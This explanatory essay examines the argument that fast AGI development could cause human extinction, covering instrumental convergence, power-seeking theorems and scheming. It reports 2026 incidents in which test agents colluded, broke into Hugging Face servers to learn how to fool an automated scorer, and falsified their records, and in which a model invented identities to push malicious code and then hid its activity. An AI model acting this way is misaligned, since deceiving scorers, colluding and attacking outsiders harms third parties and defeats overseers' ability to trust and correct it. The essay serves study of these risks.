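# The concern that building artificial general intelligence too quickly could cause human extinction

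## What do these researchers fear, and who are they?

Many people who study threats to human survival, and many in the charitable movement called effective altruism, think that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. They argue that companies are trying to build AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and that if the companies succeed, AI much more capable than any person may soon follow. They say nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and a system with other goals might cause human extinction in pursuing them once people could no longer stop it. They conclude that safety work should come first, which becomes less likely the faster companies build.

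For most of its history, this argument was about hypothetical AI. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions differ slightly, and this affects the forecasts. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines it as AI that can compete with people on the most economically valuable cognitive tasks. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, by the organisers of a 2026 meeting of leaders in the field, uses a stricter definition, requiring AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent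 of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Some of those jobs involve physical work, such as cutting hair or building houses, so several respondents gave later dates than they would have given for desk work alone.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be quick, because it sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* cites as one example AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days played it better than any person.

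Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early example in *Existential Risks* (2002). People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The story doesn't depend on malice, only on a machine that is very good at reaching a slightly wrong goal.

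Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Extinction means that every human dies. Loss of control could happen without extinction, since people might live on in a world they no longer run, but the field's own surveys tend to combine the two in one question. The organisers of the 2026 survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment", and respondents' comments suggest that they interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

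Existential risk covers extinction and some futures in which people survive. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years both fall outside this definition because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom added that this does not make such events acceptable. Loss of control meets the definition if it is permanent and makes the future drastically worse than the one people could have had.

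### Four meanings of "too quickly"

People who complain that AI is coming too quickly may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that AGI will arrive soon. The median respondent in the 2026 survey gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033. In 2025, MIRI wrote that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. An early arrival leaves less time to prepare, though it isn't harmful in itself.

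They may instead mean that capabilities will jump. The usual term is takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything. Bostrom popularised the idea of a short takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises his view that the move from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it could be very fast and could produce an extremely powerful agent whose aims conflict with ours. The date of AGI and the length of the takeoff are separate matters. AGI could arrive in 2060 and lead to superintelligence within weeks, or arrive next year and improve slowly for decades.

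Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, discussed the pace of AI progress with the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026. According to the summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind when progress is steady. If progress suddenly accelerates, the first laboratory to reach that point could effectively be many years ahead, which gives everyone a stronger reason to race to get there. Ord also expects gradual progress to make the danger visible, because people could look at what existing systems already do instead of extrapolating, as they have to today.

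A third complaint is that developers skip safety work, or do it badly, in order to ship. MIRI accuses AI companies and the research community of failing to approach alignment effectively and seriously. Participants in the 2026 meeting were milder, broadly agreeing that current safety frameworks and tests are necessary but insufficient, and that voluntary commitments need independent oversight. This complaint would still apply if the forecasts changed, because developers can cut corners on slow projects as well as fast ones.

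The last meaning of "too quickly" is relative. Safety research, laws and public institutions may be improving, but AI capabilities are improving faster. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important problems that advanced AI raises, far fewer than work on climate change, and MIRI describes governments and voters as "flat-footed". Even scrupulous developers could be going too fast in this sense, because they might run every existing test and still build a system whose safety those tests cannot measure. Society could close the gap by speeding up safety work, slowing AI development, or both.

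Most of the case for caution depends on this last meaning. Early arrival, a sudden jump and careless developers are worrying mainly because each widens the gap.

### Two communities

Existential risk research is a small academic field that did not begin with a focus on AI. Bostrom listed the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, not a firm finding.

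MIRI is the oldest of the three institutions that shaped the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned to working on that. MIRI says that by 2020 its leaders had grown pessimistic that anyone would solve the problem in time. The institute now wants all AI development to stop until someone does.

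Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For its first few years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides him and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving members, describes how AI became its main focus. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when most mainstream thinkers did not believe that AI was advancing very fast. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

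The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge covers biological and environmental risks as well as those from AI, according to its *About us* page. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started it in 2012.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and effort. It began largely with a focus on global poverty. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* traces it to projects such as GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Two people from the finance industry set up GiveWell in 2007 because they could find little good data on charities. Ord launched Giving What We Can in 2009 with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young, after calculating that if he earned a professor's salary but lived like a student, his donations over a career could cure about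 42,000 people of blindness.

Effective altruism turned towards AI later, and never completely. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71 percent of respondents supported work on global poverty, while 54 percent supported work on at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a major funder, began paying for existential-risk work around then. By 2022 roughly a third of the movement's money went to existential risk and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. By 2024 members rated AI risk about as highly as global health and poverty. An effective altruist may therefore work on global health for a whole career without having a firm opinion about superintelligence.

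The two communities overlap heavily and share much of their ancestry, so their views are not two independent judgments. Ord belonged to both, and Sandberg writes of "substantial cross-pollination" between them. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) counts Bostrom's work and MIRI's early research among effective altruism's sources, along with Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of existential risk research, distinguishes three waves. The first drew on transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits, and the second grew out of longtermism and was close to effective altruism.

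### How far they disagree

These researchers also disagree with one another. MIRI's research leaders are at one end, putting the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. On that view, the details of a company's safety plan hardly matter, because no plan based on present methods would work.

A larger group thinks catastrophe is a real possibility but far from certain. In the 2026 survey, the median estimate for extinction and permanent disempowerment combined was 25 percent, and individual estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent. People at the low end think humanity will very probably avoid catastrophe, but they still work on the problem because a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything is far more than anyone would accept from an aircraft or a power station. 80,000 Hours similarly calls AGI within a decade "surprisingly plausible (though far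 from guaranteed)" and ranks the challenges of advanced AI above every other world problem.

These respondents were not a random sample, even of people worried about AI. One commenter on the results guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another listed camps outside that group, including MIRI's, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, and a group around the AI company Anthropic that is more favourable to racing. Asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose the danger that people would use AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI.

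Other dissenters favour speed, and the most surprising of them is Bostrom. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine, so if superintelligence could bring one, they may be better off accepting even a high chance of catastrophe. In many versions of his model, however, the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026), which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

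Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of existing people. He told a critic on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not argue that this stance is correct or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström admires some things about Bostrom, but in *Full speed ahead* he reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

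### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* made news because of who signed it, and afterward it was hard to dismiss the fear of extinction as the private concern of a few philosophers and their donors. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities, the US congressman Ted Lieu, Bill Gates and the climate writer Bill McKibben. No leader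 from Meta had signed when the Center published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

But the sentence commits its signatories to very little. It contains no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen. Most importantly, it doesn't address the speed of development, and it contains no call for a pause, a slowdown, or safety work to come first. People who put the danger at 1 percent and people who put it at 90 percent could both sign it, as could someone who believes the safest course is for careful companies to reach AGI before careless ones. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which goes further than the declaration, since the signatories had ranked priorities, not likelihoods. MIRI quotes the sentence near the start of its case for halting development altogether, while Altman, Hassabis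 and Amodei also signed it and their companies continued developing AI.

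## Why might AGI escape human control?

When a machine misbehaves, its owners can normally repair it or switch it off. The argument that AGI might be different has five premises:

1. AI can come to exceed people in the abilities that bring power, such as research, planning, persuasion and computer hacking.
2. AI that capable will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
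4. Most goals give an AI system reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
5. A capable enough system would succeed.

If all five hold, people who build such a system with present methods should expect to lose control of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar argument in 2021 and put a probability on each step. None of the steps requires the system to be conscious or malicious.

MIRI argues that AI can surpass people partly because of its hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Some philosophers still doubt that anyone can build machines able to take power from humanity, though recent progress has made that position hard to defend. It is harder to settle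 what such machines would do.

### Why would AI have goals at all?

Most software doesn't want anything. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* why smarter software should be different, and why a system couldn't manage someone's finances or direct air traffic without wanting to.

MIRI answers that "wanting" here only describes behaviour. A system is goal-oriented if it keeps steering events towards a particular outcome despite obstacles. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it finds another plan if its opponent blocks one. MIRI thinks that any system able to complete long, complicated tasks must work in a similar way, because obstacles keep arising and a system that gives up or gets distracted won't finish. AI companies have a commercial reason to build systems that persist.

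This is convincing within limits, but persistence at a task is a weaker property than having one goal across all tasks. An AI agent could persist for a day at fixing a program and then have no further aim. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further, arguing that goals are only a way of describing patterns in behaviour. On their view, a trained network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and these need not share an underlying aim.

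The argument that humans could lose control of AGI depends on it being more like the chess engine Stockfish, a system that keeps the same aim when its circumstances change, including when someone tries to stop it. AI systems will probably become more like this as they take on longer tasks, because an AI that is supposed to run a company for ten years has to keep its aim through many changes of circumstance.

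### Could a superintelligence want something stupid?

Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a system can apply to any end. Intelligence alone, he argues, would therefore not make a superintelligent machine stop calculating digits of pi, though many people expect it to realise that doing so forever isn't worth a single human life.

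Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, he argues, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being able to grasp those facts.

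He allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The bigger limitation is that the thesis only concerns what is possible. Someone could accept it and still think that a machine trained by people on human writing will almost certainly end up with roughly human concerns. The thesis only rules out the idea that intelligence by itself guarantees good values.

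### A chess robot and 32 paperclips

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different goals call for some of the same actions. He concluded that some of an AI's behaviour can be predicted even if it could have almost any goal, and that an AI with harmless goals could still be harmful.

Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on his paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources, so that it can play more chess and play it better. And it will protect its goal, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. Omohundro considered fitting the robot with barriers against modifying itself, but expected it to look for ways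 around them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that some adults in his audiences had stood up red-faced and screamed at this argument, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following it.

Bostrom generalized the idea into a thesis called instrumental convergence. He listed five things that would help with almost any final goal: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. He therefore expected many intelligent agents to pursue them.

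Bostrom's example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips shows why an AGI might resist being switched off. The agent scores 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it always picks the action with the highest expected score. Once it has made the paperclips and is 99 percent sure they are all good, its expected score is 0.99. An inspection would raise that to 0.999, and another to 0.9999. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and nothing in the goal counts against inspecting again, so the agent always has a use for better cameras, more computers and more electricity. If someone comes to switch it off after the first inspection, its expected score is 0.999 if it lets them and 0.9999 if it stays on for another inspection. Even that tiny difference is enough for it to resist if resisting has no downside.

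A small penalty for each inspection can remove the agent's reason to seek more resources. If each inspection loses the agent 0.001 points, the first is still worth doing because it gains 0.009, but the second gains only 0.0009. The agent stops after one and has no further use for electricity or for staying on. In his own version, Bostrom assumes that the extra resources have no relevant downside. He also says that agents without easy ways of gathering resources, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find it worthwhile to gather more. So the danger depends on what the agent is penalized for, and harm to people restrains it only if that harm is penalized.

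### Is power useful for almost any goal?

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state s is roughly how well the agent could do from there, on average, across many possible sets of rewards:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

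V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the possible rewards. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power, and that the best policy tends to lead to them. "Tend" here means that, across every allowed way of shuffling the rewards among the states, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. A shut-down agent's only option is to stay shut down, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

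In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder as options would create many more swaps that favour crime. None of this makes him likely to rob her, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling.

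Thorstad also imagines an off switch that sends the agent to Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which it can only count sheep. Dreamland has more options than the outside world, so the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there and stay. If that is right, developers have an easy way to keep agents from resisting shutdown. But if a clever agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to how it would treat an off switch.

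These objections seem right. The theorem is sound mathematics about rewards that someone has assigned blindly, and training does not assign them blindly.

Gallow grants the blindness but finds that little follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible outcome gets a value. These values have the same average, are as likely to be high as low, and are independent of one another. Sia then works out the expected utility of each act, which is the average of these values weighted by how likely the act makes each outcome. For any two acts, such as dancing the Macarena and seizing the power grid, the expected utilities have the same average before the draw and are as likely to fall above it as below. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer dancing as seizing the grid.

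Some biases do appear when Sia has more than two options or faces a series of choices. She tends to favour acts with more predictable results, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait and choose from four others. Taking today's prize makes sense only if it is her favourite of the five, which has a one-in-five chance, so she will probably wait. But favouring later choices doesn't always lead to self-preservation. Gallow shows that Sia could well prefer repeated rounds of Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game, because every round she survives brings another choice.

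Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Only one of the five items on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals, holds up well under Gallow's analysis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even that, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

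The best reply to Gallow is that real training isn't random and may favour exactly the goals he finds rare. One of his examples is an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building an empire wouldn't help it, because that would delay the delivery. But companies also want AI that can keep a business profitable for years, and money, computers and staying switched on would all help an AI with that goal.

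In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks it may predict little, because it isn't always possible to tell which of an agent's options would bring it the most power without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents that MIRI and Bostrom worry about most.

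An AI that finds power useful would not necessarily take it from humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Those who argue that humans could lose control therefore have to show that an AI would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone else. Thorstad thinks they have mostly shown only that power would be useful to it.

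Defenders can accept nearly all of this. People refrain from robbing banks because they have other values that count against it, and defenders fear that an AI might lack those values or hold them too weakly. If taking control were easy and safe for such an AI, even a slight benefit would be reason enough to do it, as it was for the paperclip agent. Whether an AI would have those values depends on how people train it.

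### How does training go wrong?

MIRI says that developers "grow" AI systems instead of designing them. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts a huge network of numbers until the outputs score well. Engineers don't write down what the system should value, and although the resulting system works, nobody can tell what its goals are by inspecting those numbers.

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal to train for. Developers can't score everything people care about, so they score something simpler, and the system may find a way to score well without doing what they wanted. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

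Inner alignment is the problem of getting any particular goal into the system. A system can score perfectly in training without learning the intended goal, because other goals may produce the same behaviour there. Thorstad describes another agent that learned to open chests with keys in a setting where collecting keys always helped. In new settings with many more keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

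MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, and compares training to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but they ended up wanting sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Evolution missed a simple, exact target, so MIRI sees no reason to expect developers to hit a complicated one. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, objects that this argument offers an analogy in place of evidence. The analogy is also imperfect, because developers can look at a bad result, change the training and try again, which evolution could not do deliberately.

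MIRI responds that trying again only works when a failure is visible and the developers survive it. If a system understood its situation, any wrong goal would give it a reason to behave well during training and wait for a chance to pursue that goal. MIRI compares testing such a system to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game, when they know they are being observed. Punishing signs of trouble might only hide them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that penalizing a system for seeking power could end up rewarding it for doing so discreetly. An AI that has no chance of taking over is also in a different situation from one that does, so MIRI thinks developers will have to solve many of the problems "on the first critical try".

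This is the strongest and most frustrating part of MIRI's case. If an aligned system and a patient misaligned one would both behave well, developers can't tell from good behaviour which one they have. But good behaviour doesn't show that the system is misaligned either, so MIRI needs some other reason to expect it to have the wrong goal.

### Do the bad goals outnumber the good ones?

Part of MIRI's reason is that most possible goals would be very bad for people. It compares building superintelligence to a lottery in which most tickets lose. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of this argument, which is that a draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys will probably give an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith used a careful version to argue that training might produce schemers, which are AI systems that pretend to share their developers'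 aims until they can safely stop.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning implies, falsely, that neural networks can't solve problems they weren't trained on. They consider a small network that learned to add four-digit numbers after seeing only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but in practice such networks learn to add.

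Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately built networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but arrived at one that got 98.5 percent of new cases right. Training is evidently more likely to reach some solutions than others, so the number of bad solutions is very weak evidence of the chance of getting one. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

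They are right about raw counting, and this weakens MIRI's lottery comparison. Their own number is much harder to justify. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI capable of scheming would give correct answers in training whatever its real goal was, to avoid detection. A new sum will expose a network that fails at addition, but a schemer would pass that kind of test, so generalising well in the ordinary sense does not rule out scheming.

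The same commenter accepted that deception takes extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this makes schemers somewhat less likely. Another commenter described a video-game agent that had learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, because the coin was always on the right during training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem. That is encouraging, although it helped that the researchers could see what had gone wrong.

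Thorstad also takes encouragement from language models. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, and it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that a system that understands people this well is much less likely to take a badly worded instruction literally.

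That is good evidence against the fear, from old stories, that machines will obey the letter of a foolish command. It is weaker evidence about motives because, as MIRI points out, a system can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is about. Models' actions are better evidence than their answers to questions, and researchers now have a good deal of evidence of this kind from tests and real incidents.

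### Could developers build the right goals in?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks arguments that AGI might escape human control assume a bad design. He has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not intelligence, so machines won't have it unless someone builds it in. He proposes building AI that plans towards objectives its engineers specify, with guardrails as further objectives that every plan must satisfy.

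Russell answers the point about evolution by saying that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An errand is enough to give a robot a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct. LeCun can reply that the guardrails would include accepting the off switch, which would be a good answer if the guardrails worked.

LeCun's guardrails are hard to make work because a computer can't check a plan against "don't hurt anyone" until somebody turns those words into a score. For anything complicated, the scorer will probably be another trained network that makes its own mistakes. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it ends up telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They use the example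 to show that such a planner would be silly rather than scheming. But the example also counts against LeCun's proposal, because a planner that searches hard enough will find the plans its guardrails misjudge.

LeCun's design would still have one advantage, since engineers would know its objective. But the leading companies' models get their aims from training instead, so MIRI's complaint applies to them whether or not his design would work.

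### Would it succeed?

Russell compares a conflict with an AGI to playing chess against a modern program, with the whole world as the board. MIRI suggests imagining an AGI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI acknowledges that research wouldn't speed up as much as thinking, because experiments take time. But it expects such a system to need fewer experiments. It also expects the system to hide its abilities until it can act decisively.

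The chess comparison somewhat understates human advantages, because chess players start with equal armies, while humans would start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the off switches. Even Stockfish loses if it starts with too few pieces. How much this advantage helps depends on the gap in ability. A capable enough system would succeed almost by definition, so the important question is whether the first badly misaligned systems would be that capable, or would be weak enough to fail in ways that people notice. The answer depends heavily on how fast AI improves once it does AI research.

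### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on the claim that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. If it did, an AI that gathered resources would use them as its developers wished, and it would accept correction because they would intend that too. Its superior abilities would then be a concern mainly because of what the developers might do with them.

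The claim also has to be true in a strong form. Thorstad points out that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. A dangerous AI would care so little about people keeping control of their future that almost any other aim would outweigh that concern. MIRI has given good reasons to think that developers couldn't rule out such an AI with present methods, but it hasn't shown that training will usually produce one. Its confidence that extinction is the default outcome goes well beyond those reasons. Belrose and Pope are overconfident in the other direction, because they rebut one argument for expecting schemers and then treat the danger as nearly gone.

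Of the tendencies Gallow analyzed, agents' tendency to keep the goals they already have held up best. A system with that tendency might resist correction, so developers who don't know which side is right can't safely plan to find out by building the system and correcting it afterwards.

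## Do present AI systems behave as the argument predicts?

Nobody can test the argument about loss of control directly, because it concerns AI more capable than any that exists. But it implies that weaker systems, when given hard tasks, will sometimes seek access and information they weren't given, and hide this from whoever scores their work. It also implies that some will do well in training while learning something other than what their developers intended. For years most of the evidence came from toy settings, like the one where the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, began attacking real companies and people.

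### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning.

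OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. It gave each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, and the agent had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some ran its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and others ran an unreleased model that it describes as highly persistent. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. Within five days, about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they tried to learn how to fool the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to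 find clues about how it worked.

OpenAI's set-up didn't include the check they were worried about. They could have handed in their flags on the first night and passed.

METR looked at the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR thinks they joined because they expected the results to be useful to all of them and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, after recruiters pointed out that those agents were already disqualified and had nothing to lose.

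The theory of power-seeking only partly predicts this behavior. The agents did pursue access and information as means to a narrow end, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help the others once it was disqualified. Their cooperation is still bad news, because a developer who runs many copies of a model might hope that the copies would act separately, or even report one another.

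At least a fifth of the agents also showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records METR examined contain falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could see. In every case METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which is how the investigators learned so much about their motives.

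METR had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of the reading, and the agreed scope of its inquiry excluded how the agents' training had produced this behaviour. Its account is therefore much better at describing what the agents did than at explaining why they were disposed to do it.

### A real target in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident the same month. It was testing seven models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. To see the models' full abilities, it had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK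 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

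AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled this. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. In others, it had what it needed to solve the challenge within the rules but still targeted outsiders.

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. If it was mistaken, the incident would show poor judgment about its surroundings but little about its values. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet. They stopped just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far, inserting up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about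 the situation.

After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even when given all 16 facts. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

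Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at why the models said the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 bad reasons that came up in the answers. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every bad reason favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model, including less capable ones. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

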